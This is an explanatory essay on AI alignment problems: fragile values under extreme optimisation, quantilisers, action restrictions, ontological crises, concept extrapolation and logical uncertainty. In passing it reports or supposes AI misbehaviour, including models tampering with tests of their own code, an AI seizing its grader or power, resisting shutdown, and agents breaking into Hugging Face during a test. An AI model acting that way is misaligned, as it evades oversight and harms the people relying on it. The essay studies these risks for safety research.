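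Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an AI would not have to match human values exactly, without denying that those values have many parts. People's values differ, and the same person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went. Human values therefore cover a range, and an AI with values in that range might be no worse than another human in charge.

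Grace objects to the second premise, arguing that a system that learned human values from a great deal of data would more likely get everything slightly wrong than leave out a part. Someone who wrote down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose.

The recommendation example gives this objection some support. Suppose the system's goal includes all four attributes but gives $A$ and $B$ a weight of 1.1 and $C$ and $D$ a weight of 0.9. The outcome that maximises this goal has a true value of 19.9 out of a possible 20 as a sum, and about 600 out of 625 as a product. But this result depends on the curved constraint, under which each further gain in one attribute requires giving up more of the others. If the constraint were $A+B+C+D\le 20$, a system that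 gave $A$ even slightly more weight than the rest would set $A$ to 20 and the others to zero. The sum would still be 20, but the product would be zero. A small error can therefore do almost no harm or destroy all the value, depending on how the attributes trade off and how much each one's value depends on the others.

The comparison with faces also has a weakness, because an image generator produces typical faces, while an agent that maximises a learned goal looks for the highest-scoring outcome, which may not be typical. Yudkowsky now describes the danger this way too, saying that training gets some terms of the goal roughly right, but their maximum outside the training distribution is far from where the designers hoped.

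The second premise also requires a goal for which more is always better. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim is less obvious if a system only needs to bring its variables to plausible values. Some unintended goals might even be easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a high score from a grader, which developers could provide. But a modest target can be dangerous if the agent also wants to be as certain as possible of hitting it, as the title of the post on variance implies. An AI that wanted to guarantee its score forever would have a reason to take control of the grader.

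The third premise is plausible if value is something like a product of several factors. MacAskill (2025) considers this picture in *Better Futures*, where one factor close to zero is enough to ruin an otherwise excellent future. If value is a sum instead, losing one part removes only that part's value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a further difficulty in the essay *An even deeper atheism*. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition of an ideal experience, or with ideal experiences inside a simulation, so by Yudkowsky's standard their values would ruin the future. The extremal argument sets no minimum on how much values must differ, so it seems to imply that most people's ideal futures would be worthless to one another, which Carlsmith doesn't believe. AI systems may differ from people far more than people differ from one another, but then anyone making the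 argument needs to show how much difference is too much.

Yudkowsky's examples make a good case that some omissions would be disastrous, but they don't show that the errors a system picks up in training are usually of that kind.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

In the recommendation example, the designers should have stopped at a proxy score of 10. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. Under their conditions, almost any fixed consequentialist objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe. For example, a coding agent that acted at random at an electricity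 company would struggle to get a single change accepted, so it would be very unlikely to bring down the grid. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes. The right amount is hard to find because designers who see only the proxy score can't tell that 10 was the best place to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting people revise the goal at intervals. Designers who noticed that the recommendations had become monotonous could add diversity to the proxy. This works only if someone notices in time and the system accepts the change.

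Jessica Taylor proposed another kind of limit, the *quantiliser*, in work that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. It starts from a base distribution $D$ of actions, such as those a careful person might take, and ranks the actions by a utility function. Then it picks at random, with the probabilities in $D$, from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. Leaving aside an action that falls exactly on the boundary, the probability of choosing action $a$ is

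$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $q=1$ the quantiliser just imitates $D$. As $q$ approaches zero, it comes to choose the best action that $D$ contains.

Quantilising guarantees that no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $D$. Suppose a careful person would do something catastrophic once in a million decisions. With $q=0.01$, the quantiliser would do so at most once in 10,000 decisions, even if its utility function ranked every catastrophic action at the top.

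However, the quantiliser also misses very good plans. If a careful person would think of a cure for some disease once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ would find it at most once in ten million. Setting $q$ to one in a billion would let it pick the cure, but the guarantee would then no longer limit the chance of a one-in-a-million catastrophe. Risk also accumulates over many decisions. And in an unprecedented situation, the designers may have no record of what careful people do, and so nothing to base $D$ on.

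### Judging actions instead of maximising outcomes

Even if value is fragile, that may matter less than it seems. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training gives AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and create a world that is worthless to humans. In a response, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) accepts that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals would have this result, but argues that developers don't need to build an AI whose goals would be safe to optimise without limit. They need one that follows instructions and rejects options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. It can do this by considering what kind of action each option is, without trying to maximise anything.

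Carlsmith compares recognising a cat in an unusual photograph with creating the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers recognise most cats in new photographs, even though their notion of a cat is somewhat inhuman and carefully designed pictures can fool them. Creating the most cat-like image requires a much more accurate notion, because a small error in it could determine the result. Carlsmith thinks rejecting forbidden actions is more like recognising cats.

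Suppose an AI has learned to care about "schmonesty", a proxy for honesty. This would be catastrophic only if the two differed in a situation where the AI could do great harm, and the difference led it to seek power rather than just behave oddly. Carlsmith knows of no good argument that a slight change in an AI's standards for acceptable actions usually has this effect.

This argument works best for an AI that isn't pursuing an ambitious goal. Developers will want some systems to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and those systems may search for ways around their restrictions. An AI that refuses to lie might find a way to gain power without technically lying, just as Soares's system found new routes to a higher count. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem and considers it one of the two biggest for this approach. The other is how much weight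 to give the restrictions. If they have too little weight, a large enough gain will override them, but an AI with an absolute ban on lying might become obsessed with avoiding the slightest chance of a falsehood.

One reader replied that training may instil such restrictions only superficially, while the AI's strongest reasoning still aims at outcomes. Carlsmith is hopeful mainly about systems of intermediate ability, which have fewer opportunities to seize power. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives. Developers would also have to predict how a system will behave when it has a real opportunity to do great harm, using tests in which it has no such opportunity.

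### Whether present systems search this way

No physical system can maximise a utility function exactly, because the calculation is too large. Grace describes *pseudo-agents*, which tend to bring about a result without taking every opportunity to do so. For example, a program made of a huge number of if-then rules might keep a house tidy without ever looking for a strange new way to do it. In 2022 Grace guessed that trained networks were closer to pseudo-agents than to maximisers, and suggested that customers might prefer this. Developers have since built models that work as autonomous agents, but an agent can pursue a goal over many steps and still consider only a few fairly ordinary plans.

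Training is also a search over a vast number of attempts, and it sometimes finds ways to reward hack. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models it studied in 2022 too weak to manipulate their proxy deliberately, but expected that more capable models might. Models now do this when they tamper with the tests for their own code, as described in the previous section.

The results so far have mostly been mild. Marklund and colleagues describe most known examples of reward hacking as benign, and in late 2025 Carlsmith had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. When models did misbehave, they were usually pursuing something recognisable, such as finishing the task. But these systems mostly searched for ways to complete limited tasks with limited means. A model with more time to think and more resources can compare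 more plans, including more of the extreme ones that its training never covered.

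## When the concepts behind a value no longer fit

An agent can also face a new situation when the world hasn't changed but the agent has learned to describe it differently. An agent's *ontology* is the set of basic things and properties it uses to describe the world. If its goal refers to things in one ontology and it switches to another, the goal may no longer refer to anything.

### The diamond example

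Soares imagines programmers who train a system to produce diamond. They think of matter as made of atoms, so they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms in it that are bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds atoms in the system's model of the world. Later the system adopts nuclear physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool now finds no carbon atoms, so every outcome scores zero.

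The system doesn't simply stop, because it still gives a tiny probability to worlds in which carbon atoms are basic things. Suppose this probability is one in a million (an invented number), and let $D(a)$ be the amount of diamond that action $a$ would produce in such a world. The expected score of $a$ is then

$$0.999999\times 0+0.000001\times D(a)$$

The first term is the same for every action, so the second determines the choice, even if the probability is one in a trillion. Under the physics it believes, the system gives a working diamond press no credit for its output. It will take the press apart to search for basic carbon atoms if doing so has a higher $D(a)$.

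People can see that the carbon atoms are still there, as atoms whose nuclei have six protons. *Ontology identification* is the problem of getting a system to recognise in its new model the things its goal was about. Soares suggests that the system could keep its training data and, whenever it finds a better model, work out again what the labels described. In 2015 Soares thought this promising but too vague to formalise. People rarely think about objects atom by atom, so a solution would probably need world models with several levels of description.

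### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate a utility function automatically. The example is a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end, so that cell has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The translation works as follows:

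1. Describe each model with tables of probabilities. For each action $x$, the table $T^x$ gives the chance of moving from any cell to any other, and the table $A$ gives the chance of each observation in each cell. A subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.
2. Look for a map $\phi$ that turns each new cell into a set of probabilities over old cells, and a map $\psi$ that goes the other way.
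3. Measure how well each model can stand in for the other. For example, to predict a step in the new model, translate the new cell into old ones, take the step there and translate the result back. The total mismatch, where $D$ measures how far two tables diverge, is
$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$
4. Adjust $\phi$ and $\psi$ until the mismatch is as small as possible.
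5. Give each new cell the average utility of the old cells it maps to.

The table shows de Blanc's best result from ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a different, invented goal, which values the old cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility for the robot's goal | Utility for the invented goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
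| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The robot goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The method uses only how the cells respond to actions and what the robot sees in each one, so nobody had to tell the robot which cell in the new model was "the right end".

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor example, the search sometimes settled on worse maps.

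The translated goal also fails to distinguish between things that the old model treated as the same. Suppose the old model had a single state for "smiling person", and the new one separates people from animatronic figures that respond to the robot in the same way. The map would send both to the old state, so the robot would value them equally. The method doesn't help with wholly new kinds of things either. If designers made a robot cautious about gambling with one resource, nothing would make it cautious about a resource it discovers later.

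An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model of physics changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers want changes in the world, and such an agent might tamper with its inputs instead.

One critic doubts that de Blanc's crisis would happen. The critic argues that if designers wrote an agent's beliefs and goal in the same ontology, the agent could never abandon that ontology. It would have to describe new evidence in the old terms or grow more and more confused, and its utility function would still apply in either case. That seems right for an agent with such a fixed design, but it is less reassuring for neural networks, whose concepts come from training and can change with further training.

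### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the company Aligned AI, treats a change of physics as the extreme case of *model splintering*, which he thinks happens constantly. Model splintering occurs when the features used to define a goal no longer occur together or no longer make sense. In Filan's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes cases ranging from a car in an unfamiliar colour, which is obviously still a car, to new ontologies in which nobody knows how the old goal applies.

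Armstrong's toy formalism describes a model by its features, the situations it covers and the probabilities that connect the features. A simple model of a gas has pressure, volume, temperature and quantity, connected by the ideal gas law. A more detailed model might also distinguish gases by the size of their molecules. A map $q$ takes the detailed model back to the simple one by dropping the extra detail, so we can check whether the two make the same predictions. If they do, the detailed model is a pure refinement of the simple one. Usually they differ a little, which means the simple model contained errors.

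Goals can go through the same comparison. Let $R$ be a reward defined in the old model. A reward $R'$ in the new model is a candidate translation if

$$R'(e)=R(q(e))$$

for every situation $e$ that the old model covers. The reward splinters if two simple candidates disagree in some other situation, or if no simple candidate exists.

Suppose a sorting robot earns a point for each red cube it picks out. In training, every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg, so a batch of 50 red cubes and 50 blue eggs is worth 50 points whether the robot counts red things or cubes. A later batch has 30 red cubes, 15 red eggs, 5 blue cubes and 50 blue eggs. A robot that counts red things would value this batch at 45 points and one that counts cubes would value it at 35, and the training doesn't determine which is right.

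Without the restriction to simple candidates, every goal would splinter at once, because "count red things, except the one that arrives next Tuesday" also fits the training data. Armstrong leaves "simple" vague, and told Filan that the formalism might be useful only as a thinking tool.

### When people's own values run out

According to Armstrong's essay *Beyond the human training distribution*, people have a training distribution of their own, made up of the real and imagined situations about which they have at least vague preferences. The essay describes an AI chief executive that learned from examples of good and bad business decisions to maximise a company's share price. Without hacking the stock ticker or doing anything illegal, it has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, which act as companions and assistants. It gives prototypes to the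 shareholders. As the AI planned, the public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes. The plan leaves the shareholders with the only such teddies in existence, which are excellent listeners and raise their owners' social status.

Two concepts no longer fit here. The share price, which fell to zero, no longer tracks "value to shareholders". This is surprising but not morally puzzling, since someone could estimate what the teddies are worth to their owners and compare it with the loss. Whether it is moral to make the teddies is harder to judge. Most people have never considered the question and would use analogies such as pets, servants or the medical use of human tissue. Their verdict may depend on which analogy occurs to them first.

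Armstrong concludes that human values are underdefined in such cases but not undefined. People who think about the teddies may disagree, but hardly anyone would conclude that hacking the stock ticker was right. Armstrong wants AI systems to be able to reach a sensible verdict like this without a rule that covers the case. A very capable AI would often need this ability, because even a mostly good plan could have side effects as strange as the teddies.

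### Extending a concept

*Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept to situations where it no longer clearly fits. Armstrong divides the task into producing candidate extensions and then choosing or combining them, and considers the first part harder. An AI that is unsure whether its designers wanted happy people or videos of happy people has already done the harder part, because it has identified both candidates.

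Experiments with images suggested where candidates might come from. Armstrong's group used pictures with one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could classify the pictures just as well by the upper left curve of one zero, or by hundreds of other fragments. Further pictures without labels can narrow down the options. The important division is between top and bottom if many of these pictures show a zero above a one, or between left and right if they show digits made of mismatched left and right halves. An AI may therefore learn which features vary independently by observing new situations, even if nobody tells it which feature matters.

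A concept can have one successor, several or none. Armstrong thinks that energy had only one real successor when physicists moved from Newton's theory to relativity. Temperature had two: a quantity that physicists define using energy and entropy, and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in modern physics, although the prediction that a stone will sink in a pond survived. Examples from physics may be too optimistic, because its older concepts were often approximations to a simple underlying reality, whereas nobody has found a simple formula that human values approximate.

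When several extensions are plausible, Armstrong suggests a compromise between them, with diminishing returns for each. Suppose an agent can divide 100 units of effort between two candidate values and scores each by the logarithm of the effort it gets. The total score is highest when each gets 50 units. Giving either one nothing is infinitely bad, so the agent would not sacrifice one candidate completely for the other.

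Filan objected that some candidates allow no compromise. The blockchain, the record of Bitcoin transactions, grows to a new length almost every day, so in one respect the world is always outside anyone's past experience. The past behaviour of someone who has always sought a high bank balance fits two candidates. The person may want a high balance indefinitely, or may want one only until the blockchain reaches a certain length and want a low one afterwards. If an agent gives these two candidates equal weight, they cancel out and it stops caring about the balance.

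Armstrong replied that nothing in people's behaviour suggests such a reversal, that their other values don't reverse for no reason, and that they would reject the idea if asked. These are good reasons to give the reversed candidate little weight. If it has a weight of 1% and the ordinary one has 99%, the average preference is still 98% as strong as before. But as Filan pointed out, the method then depends on a prior, a judgement made in advance about which extensions are likely. A preference for simplicity isn't enough to get the prior right, since "go right" is at least as simple as "get the coin". Armstrong relies more on what people think about how their own values should develop, and a machine would first have to learn those views correctly.

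### Tests of concept extrapolation

Aligned AI tested its Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE, on the coin game described earlier. After the usual training, the company let an agent explore 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without giving it any reward. ACE compared recordings of this exploration with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at two images, one typical of each candidate reward, and picked the one for the coin. That agent then trained on its own estimate of the coin reward.

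*CoinRun* gives the results on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The final agent also turned back for coins it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. It needed far less guidance than the agents of Langosco and colleagues, which had to be trained with rewarded coins in unusual places. It still needed 50 levels of the new kind before it could reinterpret its goal, which would be too late if the first mistake were a disaster. A person could also tell the two candidates apart very easily.

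There is little independent evidence on ACE. The algorithm is proprietary, and its developers ran the test. Kahn (2023) reported the company's figures in *Fortune*, but noted that the result would have to hold up in real-world testing. Armstrong told Kahn that ACE made good progress with half as many examples, and that the company aimed to need none.

Other researchers have had some success with the same general strategy. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures how misleading a training set is by the share of examples on which a wrong rule agrees with the right one. A share of 1 means the data cannot distinguish the two rules, as in the coin game. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) tackles this case by training one network to produce several different answers. The method rewards disagreement among the answers on new, unlabelled examples,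 then uses a little extra information to select one. In one test, the researchers removed every picture that broke the link between a bird's type and its background, so that waterbirds always appeared against water. They found that a small set of diverse candidates was critical for learning quickly from a few exceptions. These results support the strategy for image and text classification, but they don't test ACE or values.

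An AI that treats its goal as an open question could solve the problem in the coin result itself. One commenter thought an AI able to do science would do this by noticing that two goals fit its past rewards, then experimenting or asking someone which was right. But this does not work for an AI that has already come to value the right-hand end.

### Armstrong's 2026 programme

In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) and related posts, Armstrong proposes a research programme to build this ability into AI systems deliberately. It follows three steps that people seem to take in unfamiliar situations:

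1. Notice that the situation doesn't fit the usual concepts, in a way that matters for one's values.
2. Work out which features and concepts are relevant, and whether a new one is needed.
3. Weigh them to reach a verdict, then criticise the verdict and repeat the process if necessary.

The first step would be useful on its own, because a system that noticed the misfit could stop or consult a person. Armstrong thinks language models are already good at the third step, since they can discuss at length what different moral theories imply. They are weaker at the first two, so they may reason well from a misleading description.

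To illustrate this, Armstrong adapted an old story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is small, pale and a bit stupid, and so isn't human. Another listener replies that the fellow fits the description. Armstrong asked Claude 5 Fable, an Anthropic model, which listener was right. Its answer supported the second listener, on the grounds that a small, pale or slow person is still a person. The answer also mentioned Diogenes and recommended finding a plucked bird, but didn't raise the possibility that the fellow was a plucked bird.

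This is weak evidence because it comes from a single prompt, and Armstrong concedes that "fellow" usually suggests a human. Many people reading the same text would probably make the same mistake, but Armstrong reports no comparison with them. A commenter pointed out that anyone watching Diogenes would see a chicken, whereas the model had only a few words. Armstrong answered that a program that described scenes to the model would fix this case but fail in others, as self-driving cars do in unfamiliar conditions. The example still shows a danger for a system that relies on reports from others, because a report that omits the central fact can change its verdict.

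Observing the world corrects an AI's beliefs but not its values. Armstrong adds that an AI can discard a concept that no longer helps it predict the world, as biologists dropped the idea of a vital force. An AI told to prevent human suffering can't drop "suffering" in the same way. Even if it comes to describe the world entirely in terms of quantum fields, it has to find something in that description to replace "suffering" in its goal.

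The programme is still mostly a plan. A commenter asked whether it meant training models on transcripts of people reasoning about new moral problems. Armstrong replied that such transcripts would help with the third step, but that people notice a misfit without putting it into words. Armstrong declined to share all the details of the alternative. Another commenter asked how anyone could verify that an AI's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong answered that a good theory of generalisation would let developers test, and partly prove, that the AI extends human values at least as well as a person would. This answer depends on the theory the programme is meant to find, and on an agreed way to score the results.

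Armstrong also expects that any method for extending values would make AI more capable in general, so wants to develop it while systems are weaker and easier to correct. Armstrong proposes doing this through a company whose ethics board would own the research and could block dangerous uses.

### Do new proofs show that models can generalise?

Armstrong believes that language models lack *strong generalisation*, the mix of abilities that lets people plan and act sensibly in new situations. On this view, models recombine what they learned from vast amounts of data, and do well on benchmarks by finding simpler patterns instead of using the abilities the benchmarks were meant to measure.

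Recent mathematics is strong evidence against the broad form of this claim. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes how a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2026. The conjecture concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. It had been open since 2008, so the model had no existing solution to memorise. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted every step. The system later improved the result twice. The proof may well combine known techniques, as many human proofs do.

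A narrower form of the claim still holds, because strong generalisation, as Armstrong defines it, includes noticing that a situation doesn't fit its description. A mathematical conjecture doesn't require this, since it comes with an exact statement that nobody has to question. One commenter thought that models generalise worse than people, but by less than critics suppose, and suggested household robotics as a better test than most benchmarks.

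A model that generalised very well in mathematics might still extend human values badly. In mathematics, a proof checker rejects every false step, so a system can try many ideas and keep what works, but nothing comparable rejects a bad extension of "suffering" or "consent". As with the sphere agent, knowing what people would want is also different from wanting it. A commenter gave the example of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents were highly capable in a situation nobody had planned for, but they did something their developers did not want.

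Armstrong agrees that the ability to solve new problems doesn't guarantee good values, and says the programme doesn't depend on models generalising poorly. If they generalise well, the work becomes more urgent.

### When an extension is correct

Some extensions of a concept are simply right or wrong. A diamond-making system that adopted nuclear physics and classified nuclei with seven protons as carbon would be mistaken, because atoms with those nuclei are nitrogen and don't form diamond. Here the old cases and the new physics together leave only one sensible answer.

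In other cases the answer depends on why someone held the value. Nuclear physics distinguishes ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which slowly decays into nitrogen. The programmers' atomic model could not represent this difference, so the goal they wrote does not specify whether carbon-14 diamond counts. The decay hardly matters if they wanted drill tips that wear out within a year, but it matters a great deal if they wanted a monument to last a million years. What the programmers wanted is a matter of fact, and a system could find it out.

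There may be no such fact about the teddies. If people's verdicts depend on which analogy they hear first, and none of their existing commitments favours one analogy over another, then no amount of information about their present values will reveal the answer. Some philosophers would say that a moral truth settles the question whatever anyone thinks, and others look to what people would conclude after long reflection. Armstrong argues that neither side has a complete moral theory that anyone could build into a machine. Even if several verdicts would be acceptable, an AI can still go clearly wrong, for example by ignoring whether the teddies suffer.

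History is an uncertain guide to which extensions succeed. Armstrong's favourite example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which contradicted what its writers intended but followed fairly directly from their words. Most people today would call it a success, but they judge it by values that the extension itself helped to form, and many people in 1776 would have called it a mistake. A disastrous change in values might look just as successful to people who had come to hold the new ones. Armstrong acknowledges that this is circular, because deciding what counts as extending a value well is itself a value judgement, which also has to extend to new cases.

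An AI system therefore needs to distinguish between not knowing what people want and people not having formed a preference. Asking them is enough if they already have a preference, but if they don't, the question helps to create one, and its wording can influence the result. An AI chief executive that wrote the briefing on the teddies could probably decide the verdict without including anything false.

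## Logical uncertainty and how to put probabilities on it

Whether the teddies are acceptable may have no answer until people form one. Many other questions have a definite answer that nobody has had time to work out, such as which of two chutes the ball will come out of in Soares and Fallenstein's box. A reasoner might know only that the box holds one of two simple machines, and think the one that sends the ball left is 70% likely. Opening the lid would then settle the question. If the reasoner already has the blueprint, and the machine has 10,000 levers, it would have to trace the ball's path to find the answer. Until then, a probability of about 50% for each chute seems sensible.

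In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out that practical questions usually mix empirical and logical uncertainty. When a disease is unfamiliar, the adviser may not know how easily it spreads or what the adviser's simulation would output for any given rate of spread. Standard probability theory explains how to learn from new observations of the disease, but not how to learn from further thinking.

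### Why standard probability excludes it

The obstacle is a rule that looks harmless. If $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$. To see why, split $B$ into the cases where $A$ is true and the cases where it is false. If $A$ implies $B$, then "$A$ and $B$" covers exactly the same cases as $A$ alone, so

$$P(B)=P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)\ge P(A)$$

Let $A$ be the blueprint together with the laws of mechanics, and let $B$ be the statement that the ball comes out on the left. If the machine sends the ball left, then $A$ implies $B$, so a reasoner who is certain of $A$ must also be certain of $B$, even before anyone has traced the levers. If the machine sends the ball right, the reasoner must be certain of that instead. Either way, the rule forbids a probability of 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues give a starker example. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that follows from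 the rules of arithmetic, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Later writers proposed suspending the rule until someone has proved that $A$ implies $B$, but this doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before the proof.

The usual defence of the rule adds to the problem. It relies on a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. People whose probabilities break the rules will accept such bets, which is supposed to show that they are irrational. But anyone who offers even odds on the ball will lose to a bookmaker who has traced its path, so by this standard only logically omniscient reasoners are rational.

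### Beliefs that a proof overturned

Experts can hold a mathematical belief for decades on good evidence and still be wrong. In the *3SUM* problem, a computer receives $n$ whole numbers and has to determine whether any three add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. *All-pairs shortest paths*, or APSP, is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of $n$ points, and the textbook method takes about $n^3$ steps. Computer scientists widely assumed that no method could lower either exponent, even slightly.

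Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, wrote down the reasons for this in about 2024, but later events had made his note out of date by the time he published it in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had looked for faster methods without success, and Gasarch thought that none existed. He wanted a stronger reason, like the theorem that a fast method for certain puzzles would give fast methods for a vast class of other problems, but doubted that anyone would find one.

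In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Their methods take about $n^{1.9992}$ steps for 3SUM and $n^{2.9995}$ for APSP. Anthropic's Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and extended it. Claude also verified the main results with the proof checker Lean. The gains are tiny in practice, but the assumptions had ruled out any reduction in the exponents. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

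This result required no new discoveries about the world. The algorithm modifies a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar modifications of other methods without success.

The case also shows how logical beliefs depend on one another. A *reduction* from one problem to another is a recipe that turns any fast method for the second into a fast method for the first. Researchers had reduced both 3SUM and APSP to a problem about finding triangles in networks, and took this as a sign that the triangle problem was hard. Suppose someone thought there was a 2% chance (an invented figure) that a fast method for 3SUM existed. To be consistent, they could give a fast method for the triangle problem at most a 2% chance, because it would imply one for 3SUM. The new algorithm then solved a version of the triangle problem, and the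 same reductions turned it into faster methods for 3SUM, APSP and many other problems, including one that biologists use to compare RNA structures.

A third assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in the same month. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of $n$ variables so that every condition in a list of short conditions holds. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster method than the hypothesis allowed, and OpenAI also announced one.

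Before October, it would have been equally unreasonable to be certain that these assumptions were true or that they were false. A theory of logical uncertainty should explain which probabilities in between were reasonable.

### Coherent probabilities and what they cost

Haim Gaifman described in 1964 what beliefs about logic should look like after unlimited thought. An assignment of probabilities is *coherent* if it meets three conditions:

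1. Every provable statement has probability 1.
2. Every refutable statement has probability 0.
3. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities.

This amounts to spreading probability over all the consistent ways of labelling every statement true or false. A real reasoner cannot start with such an assignment, because it doesn't yet know which statements are provable, but it could aim to approach one over time. Abram Demski showed in 2012 how a program could do this. It builds a theory by drawing statements at random, favouring short ones, and keeping each one that is consistent with those it already has. A statement's probability is the chance that the finished theory contains it. The program cannot always confirm that statements are consistent, but its estimates converge on these probabilities.

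Gaifman also wanted reasoners to learn from examples. Someone who sees that 1, 2, 3 and so on all have some property should become more confident that every number has it, approaching certainty as the examples approach all numbers. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined probabilities with this and several other attractive features. That same year, Will Sawin and Demski proved that no program can even approximate those probabilities. More generally, they showed that no computable way of assigning probabilities can learn from examples in Gaifman's sense while also satisfying a weak form of coherence and never ruling out statements that nobody can refute.

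Suppose a reasoner learns from examples, so that a general statement gets probability 1 whenever all its instances do. Starting from facts that a computer can check, the reasoner becomes certain of every true general statement about them, then of true statements built from those, and eventually of every truth of arithmetic. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true statements of arithmetic. If a program could approximate the reasoner's probabilities in the limit, such a formula would exist, so no program can.

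Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, make this argument precise for a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir developed in 1982. They start from two demands made by the philosopher Hilary Putnam: the language should be rich enough for science, and the probabilities should be accessible to people. The Gaifman–Snir probabilities fail the second demand because no formula of arithmetic can define them. Mercier and colleagues then weaken the framework so that it refers to what is provable instead of what is true. Formulas can define some of the resulting probabilities, but no program can compute them.

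Coherence in the limit is also a weak requirement, because people need sensible probabilities before a proof is found and it doesn't guarantee them. A reasoner could give every statement probability 0 until it finds a proof, then switch to 1, and end up certain of exactly the provable ones. Another could be 100% sure that the ball comes out on the left and also 100% sure that it comes out on the right until it finishes tracing the path.

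### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues return to the Dutch book argument but restrict the bookmaker to a reasonable amount of computing time and a limited risk. They call a reasoner a *logical inductor* if no such bookmaker can win unlimited money from it.

A reasoner's probabilities for logical statements can be defined as prices in an imaginary stock market with a share for every statement. A share in statement $\phi$ is worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner publishes a price for every share and has to buy or sell at that price. The price on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, is the reasoner's probability for $\phi$, so 75 cents means 75%.

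A *deductive process* is a list of proved theorems that grows over time. On day $n$, it might contain every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters. A *plausible world* on day $n$ is any way of labelling statements true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything on the list so far. Many plausible worlds contain contradictions that nobody has found yet.

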